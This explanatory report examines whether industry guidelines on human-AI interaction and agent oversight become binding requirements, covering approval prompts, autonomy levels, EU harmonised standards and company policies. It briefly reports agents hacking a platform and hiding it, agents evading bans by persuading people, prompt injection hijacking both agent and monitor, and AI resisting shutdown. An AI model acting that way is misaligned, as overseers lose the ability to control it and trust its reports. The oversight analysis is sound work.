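# Industry guidelines for human-AI interaction and whether they become binding requirements for AI agents

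## What the guidelines ask for and what would make them binding

Human-AI interaction guidelines are design advice on how an AI system should behave towards its user, including when it should ask for approval, how it should show what it is doing, and how the user can stop it or undo what it did. Technology companies and industry consortia publish these guidelines; a well-known example is Microsoft's 2019 list of 18. Following them is voluntary, but several official texts contain similar demands. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. How much of the companies' advice a regulator, court or customer can now enforce, and how much merely resembles the law, varies from text to text.

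The question matters most for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, to carry out tasks in several steps with limited human direction. If a chatbot gives a bad answer to a question about flights to Lisbon, the reader can ignore it. An agent given the same request can search the airlines' sites, choose a flight, enter the passenger's name and pay, so a bad choice costs the fare. Such agents are now ordinary products, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 of the most widely used, including chat assistants with tools, browser agents and agents for businesses.

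Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that it is up to the developer to decide which of these steps the agent takes alone and at which it stops to ask, and that the decision does not simply follow from how capable the agent is. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement. An excellent booking agent can have little autonomy because its developer makes it check with the user before every click, and a crude program that looks up one fare every hour can run unattended for months.

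They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, agency depends on the agent's tools, so a developer worried about unwanted purchases can reduce agency by withholding the payment tool, or reduce autonomy by supplying the tool and requiring the user's consent for each purchase. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the distinction but doubt that developers in regulated fields can set the two separately. As an agent does more alone, people have fewer chances to correct it, so it should be able to affect less.

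### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user. Their example is a research assistant, but the levels are also easy to apply to an agent that books a trip to Lisbon.

At level 1 the user is an operator. The user plans the trip and makes the bookings, and the agent helps on request, for instance by summarising the fare rules. The agent may suggest a flight but acts on the suggestion only if the user agrees. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The user and agent draft an itinerary together, and the agent looks for flights while the user picks a hotel. The user can edit the plan or take over the agent's work at any time.

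At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent leads the planning of the trip and asks about preferences along the way, such as whether a long layover is acceptable. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over directly. At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent chooses the flight and hotel itself and returns to the user only when it lacks a password, meets a failure it cannot get around, or needs approval for a consequential action such as the payment. It asks the user to accept or reject the hotel it has chosen, whereas a level 3 agent asks what the user wants from a hotel.

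At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent books and pays, and the user can only read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch.

The approval prompt, which asks the user to accept or refuse an action before the agent takes it, is used mainly at level 4. Feng and colleagues leave two problems with it unsolved. Users who see many prompts may approve them without reading them, and the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. Paying for the flight clearly is, but it is easier to miss that entering a passport number on an unfamiliar site or accepting conditions that rule out a refund is too.

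One way around the recognition problem is to fix the stopping points in advance. Safin and Balta call such a stop a checkpoint. The agent pauses at the same step every time, however confident it is. They contrast this with escalation, where the agent decides when to hand a step to a person. An auditor can check whether there is a checkpoint before payment, but an escalation rule is harder to audit because it depends on how well the agent judges its own limits.

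An action can be irreversible even if the user approved it. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorised it, and class payments among the actions that are hard to undo. For example, a traveller who approves a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city has exercised control over the purchase but still loses the money.

### Before, during and after

Human oversight is the ability of a person to monitor, understand, override, reverse or stop an AI system. It can happen before, during or after an action. Users can approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it, when there is nothing to undo. They can monitor the agent while it works and stop it if they see it enter the wrong date in a form. They can also review the action afterwards, when they read the confirmation and may still be able to cancel.

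A guideline that provides only for testing an agent before release, or only for reviewing its results, leaves gaps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing results is not enough, because reviews miss many errors and some consequences are irreversible by then. Testing before release is not enough either, since nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take. They conclude that people need to supervise agents while the agents are running.

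This is a lot to ask of users, because an agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can read them, and repeated prompts lead to what the paper calls approval fatigue. Mitchell and her co-authors also complain that industry guidelines tell users to "audit" and "double-check" while the products give them almost no means of doing so. Their position paper is meant to persuade, but this complaint points to a difficulty in turning the advice into a rule. An inspector can easily establish that a prompt appeared, but would find it much harder to establish whether the person who clicked on it understood the booking.

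### Where a design rule can stand

Take the sentence "the agent asks the user before it pays". Its force depends on the kind of text that contains it.

When a company publishes a guideline as advice, outside developers can ignore it without explaining why. If the company copies the guideline into an internal policy, its own staff have to comply, and a manager can hold back a release that doesn't. But customers may never see the policy, and the company can change it at any time.

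A technical protocol is a set of rules by which programs exchange messages. Protocols are partly self-enforcing, since a program that gets the message format wrong cannot communicate with the others. This works poorly for rules about people. If the booking agent sends the airline a well-formed order, the airline's server cannot detect whether anyone saw a confirmation screen first.

A voluntary standard is a specification from a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Firms choose whether to use it, but a firm that claims to conform makes a claim that a buyer or certifier can test. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to translate a law's requirements into technical specifications. It is also voluntary, but firms that follow it gain a legal advantage. A contract clause binds only the parties, and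 a supplier that breaks it can lose the contract. A statute binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and a breach can lead to a fine or a recall.

The same sentence can appear in several of these places at once. A customer can write a voluntary standard into a purchase contract, for example, and the supplier then has to meet it.

How binding a rule is depends heavily on its verb. *RFC 2119* (Bradner, 1997) defines the verbs used in internet protocol specifications. "MUST" and "SHALL" mark an absolute requirement. "SHOULD" means that there may be valid reasons to depart from the rule, provided that the implementer understands and weighs the consequences. "MAY" marks an option. Bradner adds that the force of these words depends on the requirement level of the document they appear in, so a "MUST" in an optional specification is absolute only for those who have adopted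 the specification.

KANBrief (2015), a German newsletter on standards and occupational safety, describes a similar convention in international and European standards. "Shall" expresses a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "may" a permission. A firm can disregard a recommendation and still comply with the standard, but according to KANBrief, a judge or a contract partner in a dispute could take the view that the firm knew of the recommendation and had to follow it.

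### How a harmonised standard gains legal effect

According to the European Commission's published answers on standards for the AI Act, the Commission sends a request to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, naming the legal requirements that the standards should cover. Human oversight is one of ten areas in the request. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the text with experts from industry, academia and society. Commission representatives attend its meetings as observers and advisers but do not draft. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, places a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, together with an annex that maps the legal requirements to the standard's clauses.

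Until that reference appears, the standard has no special status under the EU AI Act. Once it does, Article 40 requires authorities to presume that a high-risk system that meets the standard also meets the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them (a "presumption of conformity"). The burden of proof then falls on any authority that believes the system is unlawful.

The European Commission's *Harmonised standards* page states that firms are free to choose another way to comply. *European standards*, from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), explains that these firms must then prove compliance themselves. A harmonised standard is therefore harder to ignore than the word "voluntary" suggests, and its choice of verbs matters in practice. If it says only that a provider "should" include an approval prompt, the provider can leave the prompt out and still conform to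 the standard.

The legal duties will apply whether or not the harmonised standards are ready. The law firm Paul Weiss notes in *Next stop on the digital omnibus* that a 2026 amendment dropped a plan to link the deadlines to the standards' readiness. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

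### Four questions for any rule

Whether a guideline is an enforceable requirement or advice depends on four things, regardless of the document's title: whether it is worded as a command or a recommendation, whether anyone can test a product's compliance, who does the checking, and what happens after a breach.

A European rule about online shopping shows what a full set of answers looks like. On 19 July 2018 a German consumer, called B. in the court papers, used Booking.com to reserve four rooms at the Goldener Anker hotel in Krummhörn-Greetsiel. He did not turn up, and the hotel billed him 2,240 euros, Courthouse News reported. B. argued that the wording of the booking button had not made clear that he would have to pay.

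The EU's consumer rights directive, quoted in Lawyers Week's *CJEU online orders*, requires the trader to label the button "order with obligation to pay" or use an equally unambiguous phrase. Anyone can test compliance by reading the button. *Contract by electronic means* (2022), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on the B. case, adds that only the words on the button count, whatever the rest of the page explains. Courts check compliance when a trader and a customer have a dispute. If the label is wrong, the order does not bind the consumer.

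A typical guideline is that an agent should ask before taking consequential actions. This is a recommendation, and testing whether an agent follows it requires a definition of "consequential". Nobody outside the company has the job of checking, and there is no penalty if the agent never asks. Changing "should" to "must" would make the wording mandatory without adding a definition, an outside checker or a penalty.

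The button rule has its own limits, which any rule on approval prompts would share. It requires a clear label, but a hurried customer can click the button without taking the label in. It also protects only a person who reads the button. When a booking agent operating at level 5 presses it, the label still meets the test even though the traveller never sees it.

### Descent and resemblance

Showing that a guideline became a binding rule takes a citation, a drafter who worked on both texts, or wording so close that copying is the likely explanation. Similar content is not enough, because people who think about the same machine tend to arrive at the same precautions, such as an off-switch, without reading each other's advice.

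Documents can also resemble each other because they share an older source. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces graduated scales of automation back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Two later scales may therefore look as if one was based on the other when both derive from those ten levels. ARC itself clearly borrows from Feng and colleagues, whom it cites for the five user roles it adopts.

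Shared terms can mislead readers even about content. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, presents the five user roles alongside an older scale by Morris and colleagues, and both include a "consultant" and a "collaborator". In the older scale, these roles belong to the AI, not the user. "AI as a consultant" describes a system that contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas "user as a consultant" describes an agent that runs the task and asks the person for advice, which reverses the division of labour.

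People who helped draft both the guidelines and the standards are harder to trace than citations. Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, and outsiders have disputed how open the process is. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry after Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group concerned about the transparency and inclusiveness of AI standard-setting, filed a complaint against the Commission.

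Proving that one text is based on another also doesn't establish how much of the original was kept. Safin and Balta mark their table of autonomy levels as adapted from Feng and colleagues. But in the original, the observer at level 5 can only read the logs or shut everything down, while in the adapted table the observer "monitors and can intervene".

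## Microsoft's 18 guidelines and what the company made of them

Microsoft's 2019 guidelines condense recommendations for AI interfaces that researchers and designers had published over more than 20 years. These were scattered across so many conferences, journals and blogs that a working designer was unlikely to find them. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) collected 168 of them and reduced them to 18 short rules. Almost all of the paper's 13 co-authors worked at Microsoft.

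### How 168 recommendations became 18

The team drew on research papers, public articles and guidelines from inside and outside the company. It compared the industry material with a sample of AI products and with customers' reviews and bug reports. Three members then grouped the recommendations into 35 ideas. They discarded ideas that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), specific to one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or equally applicable to ordinary software, which left 20.

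In the second phase, eleven team members tested the draft on 13 products and features they chose, looking for places where the design followed or broke a guideline. Two of the guidelines the team dropped at this stage would have been useful for agents. One advised designers to inform the user when to take control, and the other to fall back to a human where appropriate. The team found few examples of either and treated both as cases of a broader guideline, "Scope services when in doubt". That was sensible for the email filters and photo organisers they inspected, which seldom do anything a person would need to take over, but the final list has no separate advice on handing control back.

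The team rewrote each surviving guideline to start with a verb, use about three to ten words and avoid conjunctions, so that a designer can tell whether an interface follows it. This makes the guidelines easier to test than most design advice.

In the third phase, the team recruited 49 practitioners, mostly researchers and designers, through mailing lists at a large software company. Each evaluated one AI feature of a product they already knew, such as route planning in a navigation app or album suggestions in a photo organiser. Together they covered 20 popular products in ten categories, and most products had two or three evaluators. Participants looked for examples of each guideline, rated how clearly the product followed or broke it, and marked guidelines that did not apply. They also rated the wording of each guideline from "very confusing" to "very clear".

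The team reworded nine guidelines after this study. In the last phase, eleven experts compared the old and new versions and preferred the new wording for eight of the nine.

### What the study measured

After removing duplicates and misreadings, Amershi and her co-authors had 785 responses. The product followed the guideline in 313 cases, broke it in 277 and fell in between in 89. In the other 106, the practitioner thought the guideline did not apply. The practitioners found examples of every guideline in most product categories, which is good evidence that the advice is relevant to many kinds of software.

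The study did not measure whether the guidelines made anyone safer. Participants inspected products as designers, and nobody compared users of a product that followed the guidelines with users of one that didn't. The study therefore can't show whether people notice more of an AI system's errors when a designer follows the list, a question that later experiments on overseers address more directly. When Microsoft calls the guidelines "validated", it means that practitioners understood them and could recognise them in real products. Vorvoreanu, Amershi and Collisson (2019), in an article also titled *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, describe the result similarly, saying that the team revised the list until experts confirmed it was clear and specific.

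Products broke some guidelines far more often than they followed them, including three that would help a person who has to supervise the system: making clear how well the system works, explaining why it did what it did, and providing global controls. Companies did better at showing relevant information and remembering recent activity, which also make a product pleasant to use.

The other finding concerns "Scope services when in doubt", the guideline that had absorbed the advice on when to take control. Some participants found it hard to judge in one sitting whether a product followed it. One said this would take a long time with the product, and perhaps some knowledge of its inner workings. An inspector usually can't see whether the system was in doubt, and the same problem arises with escalation rules.

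### One payment under the guidelines

Suppose a booking agent has found a non-refundable flight to Lisbon and is about to pay with the user's stored card. Eight of the 18 guidelines are relevant to the user's ability to oversee that payment.

Two of the guidelines apply before the agent starts. Designers should make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it. The user should know that the agent can pay for flights as well as search for them, and roughly how often it gets a booking wrong. In the 2019 study, one participant cited a music service that introduced its suggestions with "we think you'll like" as an example of good practice. That wording is enough for a song suggestion, but a traveller deciding whether to let an agent use a credit card unsupervised needs more detail, such as which kinds of booking tend to go wrong.

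The guideline "Scope services when in doubt" applies when the agent is choosing the flight. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* illustrates it with Word's AutoReplace feature, which offers several corrections when it can't determine which one the writer wants. If the user asked for a flight "next Friday", the agent could ask which Friday. This works only if the agent recognises the ambiguity. If it is confident about the wrong Friday, it will pay for the flight without asking.

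The guideline also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Eric Horvitz, one of the co-authors, had addressed this in 1999, in a set of principles for software that shares the initiative with its user. Eight of the 18 guidelines correspond to his principles, but none corresponds to the one that the system should work out the best action in light of costs, benefits and uncertainties. By that reasoning, an agent should ask before buying an expensive ticket even if it is fairly sure of the date. For agents, this is probably the most important principle that Amershi and colleagues omitted. They left it out because it governs how developers build the underlying model, and they wanted guidelines that a designer could check by looking at the interface.

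Once the agent is working, the user may want it to stop. Designers should "support efficient dismissal" by making an unwanted service easy to dismiss or ignore. One participant's example was a shopping site that placed its recommendations far enough down the page that users could scroll past them. But ignoring an agent does not stop it. The user needs a way to halt the agent partway through a purchase and then find out whether the payment went through.

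Designers should also support correction by letting the user edit the result or recover from an error. The study's example was a voice assistant that displayed a new reminder with the words "Tap to Edit". The assistant's maker controls the reminder, so it can let the user change it at will. If an agent buys a non-refundable plane ticket, however, the user can't get the money back by editing the booking in the agent's interface, because the airline controls the ticket.

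If the user next looks for an explanation, an agent following "Make clear why the system did what it did" might report that it chose the cheapest fare that included a suitcase. That could reveal a misunderstanding and prevent the same mistake on the next trip, but the guideline concerns explanations of what the system has already done, and by then the agent has paid for this trip.

The guideline "Convey the consequences of user actions" concerns how the user's actions will change the AI system's later behaviour. In the paper's example, a social network tells people that hiding an advertisement will affect which ones they see in future. The guideline does not require a warning that the ticket is non-refundable, and none of the 18 guidelines covers how the system's own actions affect the user's bank balance.

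The guideline closest to an approval rule is "Provide global controls", which calls for letting users set how the system behaves in general. A setting that made the agent ask before spending more than 50 euros would satisfy it, but so would many less useful settings. The guideline leaves open whether there should be a spending limit and whether it should be on by default.

The list therefore has no rule that an AI system should ask before taking a consequential action. Amershi and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work that Donald Norman and Kristina Höök had both already recommended verification steps, or limits on autonomy, to prevent unwanted actions by intelligent systems. Such a rule would have been of little use in the products under study, where the worst outcome was usually a poor suggestion.

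The 2019 team did not anticipate agents that spend money, but its paper warns that high-risk fields, such as financial systems, robot-assisted surgery and semi-autonomous vehicles, may need guidelines of their own. Microsoft's page adds that the team developed and tested the guidelines on graphical interfaces and did not intend them as a simple checklist. A company that cites the 18 guidelines as evidence that its agent is under control is using them for a purpose they were not designed for.

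### Google's and Apple's versions

Google and Apple published their own guidance within weeks of Microsoft's conference paper. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) sorted nearly 200 statements from the three companies into a single scheme.

| | Microsoft | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction | People + AI Guidebook | Human Interface Guidelines for Machine Learning |
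| Released | May 2019 | May 2019 | June 2019 |
| Guidelines | 18 | 113 | 59 |
| Stated basis | Literature, industry sources and a study with practitioners | Product teams' experience and academic research | No references or data |
| Relative emphasis | Users' understanding of the system | Training data and model design | Smooth use, including calibration and preventing errors |

The figures on emphasis are shares of each company's list, so they show what the companies wrote about most, not how good the advice is. Nearly 40 per cent of Microsoft's guidelines concern what users expect of the system and how they think it works. Google's guidebook discusses at length how to choose and maintain training data, which Microsoft and Apple barely cover. Only Apple covers calibration, in which a product adjusts itself to a new user, and it advises developers to let people cancel calibration at any time.

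Only Microsoft explained in detail how it developed and evaluated its list. Apple's document appears to rest on the company's established design principles. That may be a good source, since Apple has long experience in interface design, but outsiders cannot examine it.

All three lists cover what to do when the system is wrong, and Microsoft's advice on easy dismissal is one of the 26 statements about errors. But none of the twelve categories in the combined scheme covers approving an action in advance or supervising a system while it works. Microsoft's list has the same omission, probably for the same reason, since in 2019 all three companies were mostly writing for products that make predictions and suggestions.

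Wright and colleagues considered many of the guidelines "aspirational rather than practical" and called for research into how far the companies follow their own advice. They also pointed out that a few very large firms control the guidelines and may have reasons to emphasise different things from everyone else. In Microsoft's own study, practitioners found almost as many violations of its guidelines as applications, but this is only partial evidence of whether the company follows its own advice, because only two of the 20 products were Microsoft's.

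### When the user becomes an overseer

Google, Apple and Microsoft wrote their guidelines mainly for people who use AI to do something for themselves. An overseer instead checks a system's work, often on behalf of somebody else. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) examines what overseers want from an interface and compares the results with the three companies' guidelines.

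They ran four workshops, each for three people with grading experience in computer science or psychology. An AI model had marked the students' answers, and the participants had 20 minutes to check 82 of them, or about 15 seconds per answer. Afterwards they discussed what had gone wrong and designed a better interface on paper.

Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They knew that their task was to oversee the system, but the familiar layout of answers and points led them back to grading. They found this slow and frustrating, and later preferred to focus on selected cases, such as students who had narrowly failed.

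Faas and colleagues found that the industry guidelines already covered much of what the participants wanted, including a better understanding of the AI and feedback on their own work. They identified three gaps.

The first concerns the overseer's role. Google's guidebook recommends that AI assist with tasks people find stimulating instead of taking them over. But there may be good reasons to automate such a task in some high-risk work, and the person left to supervise it then needs an interface that makes the new role clear and worth doing.

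The second gap is that the industry guidelines advise developers to make the AI fit the user's habits, while the workshop participants wanted an interface that would change their habits, which were part of the problem. Two of the four groups left out the option to accept or reject each grade because it would have encouraged them to judge every answer again.

The existing guidelines largely leave out overseers' relationships with other people. Participants wanted to discuss odd cases with colleagues and to feel that their work helped the students.

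The second gap matters for approval prompts, which also ask users to accept or reject single items. A prompt for each small step might lead users to redo the agent's work, or to stop checking and approve everything. The case for a prompt is much stronger before an irreversible payment than before each search.

The study had only twelve participants, aged 20 to 32, who worked without an agent and took no actions that were hard to reverse. Nobody tested whether the paper designs helped people find more errors, so the study is better evidence of what overseers find missing than of what would make them effective.

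Faas and colleagues also use an account by Sterz and others, in which an effective overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, stay attentive and in control of their own conduct, and want to do the job properly. Microsoft's guidelines help with the first two through correction, controls and explanations. They help much less with the last two, which depend on workload, training and job design as well as on the interface.

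### From a toolkit to a company standard

Inside Microsoft, the guidelines first became a set of design tools. The Human-AI eXperience (HAX) Toolkit combines them with a planning workbook, reusable design patterns and a "playbook" that generates likely failures for a team to test, according to a webinar description by Amershi and colleagues. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page reports that the guidelines were a response to practitioners, one of whom complained that "There aren't any real rules". The toolkit still does not set rules. The same page advises teams to use the workbook to decide which guidelines to prioritise and how to implement them, so a team can use the toolkit as intended and still decide against, say, global controls.

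The Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal policy for building AI systems, is closer to a rulebook. The company made the second version public in June 2022. According to Microsoft (2022), the Standard breaks broad principles such as accountability into goals, sets requirements that teams must meet for each goal, and matches those requirements with tools that can help. Human oversight is one of the goals.

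Under the Standard, teams complete Microsoft's impact assessment template. For Goal A5, "Human oversight and control", which applies to all AI systems, they have to identify the person or group responsible for oversight and control in each intended use. The 18 guidelines have no such requirement and instead describe how a product should treat whoever is using it. For a company's travel-booking agent, the responsible person might be a travel manager who never sees the individual prompts.

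Some evidence suggests that the Standard draws on the 18 guidelines, but it is limited. Packt's *Professional bodies and industry standards*, a publisher's overview, describes the 2022 version as emphasising the use of guidelines for human-AI interaction. This second-hand summary doesn't specify whether teams must apply the guidelines or may use them as one of several tools. There was also an institutional link, since Aether, Microsoft's company-wide advisory committee on responsible AI, hosted the work on the guidelines, and Amershi co-chaired its working group on human-AI interaction. According to Microsoft's reference guide, more than 30 people, including research scientists, designers and lawyers, wrote the 2022 Standard. That makes some influence likely, but it doesn't establish which ideas came from where.

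Microsoft rewrote the Standard in 2026, partly because of agents. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* page says the new version has separate chapters for developing and deploying AI, and different requirements for models, platform services and applications. The company's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) adds that some core requirements always apply while others depend on the scenario. More than 80 employees helped shape the revision. The company also reviewed over 100 enacted and proposed laws for it, so if the new Standard resembles Article 14 of the EU AI Act, Microsoft may well have taken the idea from the law.

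Before release, a central process checks that teams have dealt with the risks. The report's page does not specify who gives the final approval or what happens when a product team disagrees. Its example of a product that the policy now covers is Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks that combines user approvals with limits on what it can access. Microsoft has thus given its own agent the precaution that was missing from the 2019 list.

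### A code for the model itself

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops in-house. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page document should guide model development from 2027. The 2019 guidelines covered only what a designer can put on a screen, whereas the Code covers how the model itself behaves.

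Under the draft, Microsoft's AI must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that people can understand, and must treat any violation of the Code as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The last requirement addresses the worry that an AI system will go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Suppose the rules forbid a booking agent from spending money without approval, and the last cheap seat on a flight appears while the user is asleep. The agent should let the seat go, because buying it would count as a failure even if the user would have been delighted with the ticket.

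This is much stronger than "support efficient dismissal", which was largely about sparing users annoyance. It also addresses something the interface guidelines left out, since a stop button does little good if the agent works around it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, linked the urgency of the subject to an incident in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done.

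Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks, and Suleyman said that the company would then use the Code to train its models. Training can make a model more likely to accept shutdown, but can't guarantee that the model always will. The requirement is also harder to verify than a rule about buttons, because a tester can observe a model resisting shutdown but can't prove that it never would, however many tests it passes.

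### Whether internal policy counts as enforcement

The Responsible AI Standard binds Microsoft's own staff, as any internal policy would. For product teams, this is a real advance on the 18 guidelines, which they could set aside after a discussion.

For everyone else, the Standard is closer to a promise, since Microsoft interprets the requirements and checks its own products. The highlights on its report page mostly cover activity, such as responsible AI training for nearly 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers. They don't include how often the review stopped a release or allowed an exception, which an outsider would need to know to judge how strict the review is.

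Publication still has some value. A customer can watch whether Copilot Cowork asks for approval before it acts, and researchers will be able to test whether a released model accepts shutdown. If they find a discrepancy, they can publicise it or stop using the product. This puts pressure on a company that sells to cautious businesses, but only over behaviour visible from outside. Neither the Standard nor the Code gives an outsider the power to demand a correction.

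By contrast, Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* is a set of contract terms, despite its similar name. It applies to customers that build applications with Microsoft's AI services, including applications that act autonomously, and requires them to put strong technical controls on what their applications decide and do. Microsoft can enforce these terms against its customers, but they can't enforce the oversight requirements against Microsoft unless their own agreements include them.

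## Guidance for AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Model Context Protocol

One of the main recommendations in OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* is that an AI system should ask before it takes a consequential action. Microsoft's 2019 list had no such rule. Later documents from OpenAI and Anthropic keep the rule but apply it to fewer and fewer of an agent's steps, because agents now take far more steps than a person can approve.

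### What OpenAI recommended in 2023

OpenAI's case for human approval starts with the difficulty of testing agents. A long task needs many correct steps, so rare errors add up. If a booking agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and a trip takes 50 steps, it has about a 60 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake, assuming the errors are independent. OpenAI argued that until developers can test agents better, they may have to rely more on other safeguards, such as human approval for high-stakes actions like a large, irreversible financial transaction.

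OpenAI saw two weaknesses in asking users to approve an agent's actions. Users may lack the context to understand what they are agreeing to, and users with many actions to approve will decide on each one quickly. OpenAI asked, but did not answer, whether minimum review times could stop approval from becoming a "rubber stamp" and whether some acts, such as forming a contract, should always need the user's consent.

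OpenAI suggested banning some actions instead of prompting for approval. But an agent might get around a ban, for instance by emailing a person and persuading them to do the forbidden thing. Deployers, the companies that build and run the application, could also make agents "time out" periodically until someone reauthorises them.

The paper also recommends practices for the time between approvals. By default, an agent should assume that users would prefer it not to spend their money, and should choose the least disruptive way to reach the goal. It should show its reasoning and keep a ledger of its actions, although OpenAI warned that a model's written reasoning may not be what drives its decisions. Keeping a ledger slows the agent down less than asking for approval, so a ledger can cover more actions. OpenAI added that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse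 than actions that need approval. For example, a hotel booking with free cancellation could just appear in the ledger, while a non-refundable flight would need approval.

Since few users have time to read a long ledger, a second AI system could monitor the first. OpenAI pointed out that this might double the computing cost, which would tempt competing companies to cut back on monitoring. The monitor could also fail together with the agent. For example, an instruction hidden in a web page (a "prompt injection") could hijack both the agent and the monitor if both read it.

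Users should always be able to stop an agent, either completely or for one kind of action, for instance by withdrawing its access to a bank card. They should also be able to stop any other agents it has started. Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause new problems. In OpenAI's example, an agent arranging a meeting for five people has sent two invitations when the user shuts it down. The agent should already have prepared a fallback, such as a message telling those two people that the meeting may not happen.

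OpenAI called these practices an initial outline and said they were not enough on their own. Most are worded with "could" or "may", and each group ends with a list of open questions. The paper suggests that deployers "could be required" to guarantee a shutdown procedure, but it doesn't specify who would require this.

### From approving steps to approving plans

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* set out five principles that Anthropic "aims" to follow: human control, transparency, alignment with people's values and expectations, privacy, and security. Under the first, people should keep control over how an agent pursues its goals, especially before high-stakes decisions. For example, an agent might find that a company is overspending on software subscriptions, but the company would probably want to approve any cancellations.

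The framework is more specific about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, Claude Code can read the files in its working directory without asking but needs approval for anything that modifies code or systems. Users can follow its to-do list, stop it, redirect it, or give it lasting permission for routine tasks. This default is much easier to test than the principle behind it, because anyone who installs the product can check whether it asks before editing a file.

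Approval prompts worked less well as tasks got longer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that users sometimes tune out the prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. Some tasks are now too long for anyone to usefully approve every step. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

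Anthropic's solution in Claude Code is Plan Mode, in which the agent presents its whole plan for the user to edit and approve before anything happens. The user can still intervene during the work. For a trip to Lisbon, the user would approve the itinerary once instead of approving each search and booking. But the agent writes the plan before it has all the relevant information. If the hotel turns out to be full, the approved plan leaves it unclear whether the user would accept a hostel across town.

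The agent then has to recognise that it should ask. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Anthropic found that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, whereas users interrupt it only slightly more often. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Claude asks at the right moments. Anthropic also notes that the field has no standard way to compare how reliably agents reveal their uncertainty, and that nobody independently verifies the companies' tests.

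Claude Code can also hand parts of a task to subagents that work in parallel, so the user no longer has a single sequence of actions to follow. Anthropic says it is still exploring how people should oversee this kind of work.

OpenAI has gone further and delegated some approvals to AI. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's own staff use Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. Inside the sandbox, it can mostly act without approval. Before acting outside it, Codex sends the planned action and some recent context to a second agent, the auto-reviewer, which can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. Other requests still need a person's approval.

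OpenAI's developer documentation presents automatic review as an improvement for long-running work. Automatic review spares users many trivial prompts, which should leave them more attention for serious ones. But in 2023 OpenAI proposed a second AI system mainly to check logs that people had no time to read, while the Codex reviewer decides whether an action goes ahead. OpenAI's earlier warning that the same hidden instruction could mislead both an agent and its monitor therefore matters more now. The company's account of Codex gives no error rate for the reviewer.

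Other controls have become firmer. A company's administrators can impose settings on Codex that individual users can't override, such as a ban on working outside the sandbox, and logs can record each approval decision. An employer can therefore turn advice into a binding rule for its staff, but it chooses the rule and may choose a lax one.

OpenAI tries to strike the same balance. According to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

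### A tool call, step by step

An agent from either company often needs tools that belong to someone else, such as an airline's booking system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, is an open standard for connecting models to such tools. It involves a model, a server that offers the tools, and a client, which is the part of the user's application that passes messages between the two. With an airline's server, a booking would go like this:

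1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns a list with each tool's name, a description and the inputs it needs. One tool might book a flight, given a route, a date and a passenger's name.
2. The model picks the booking tool and fills in the inputs.
3. The client sends the server a call containing the tool's name and those inputs.
4. The server makes the booking and returns the result, or an error if, say, the departure date is in the past.
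5. The client gives the result to the model, which decides what to do next.

The user's best chance to refuse is between steps 2 and 3. The client can hold the call, show the user the flight and the price, and send the call only if the user agrees. Users may also be able to disable the booking tool earlier, before the model can choose it. After step 3, the airline may already have sold the ticket.

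In the July 2026 version of MCP, the server can also ask for more information before it completes a call, so an airline could request a final confirmation. But the client supplies the answer and could do so without asking anyone. Every opportunity for a person to refuse therefore depends on how the developer designed the client.

### A "should" among many "musts"

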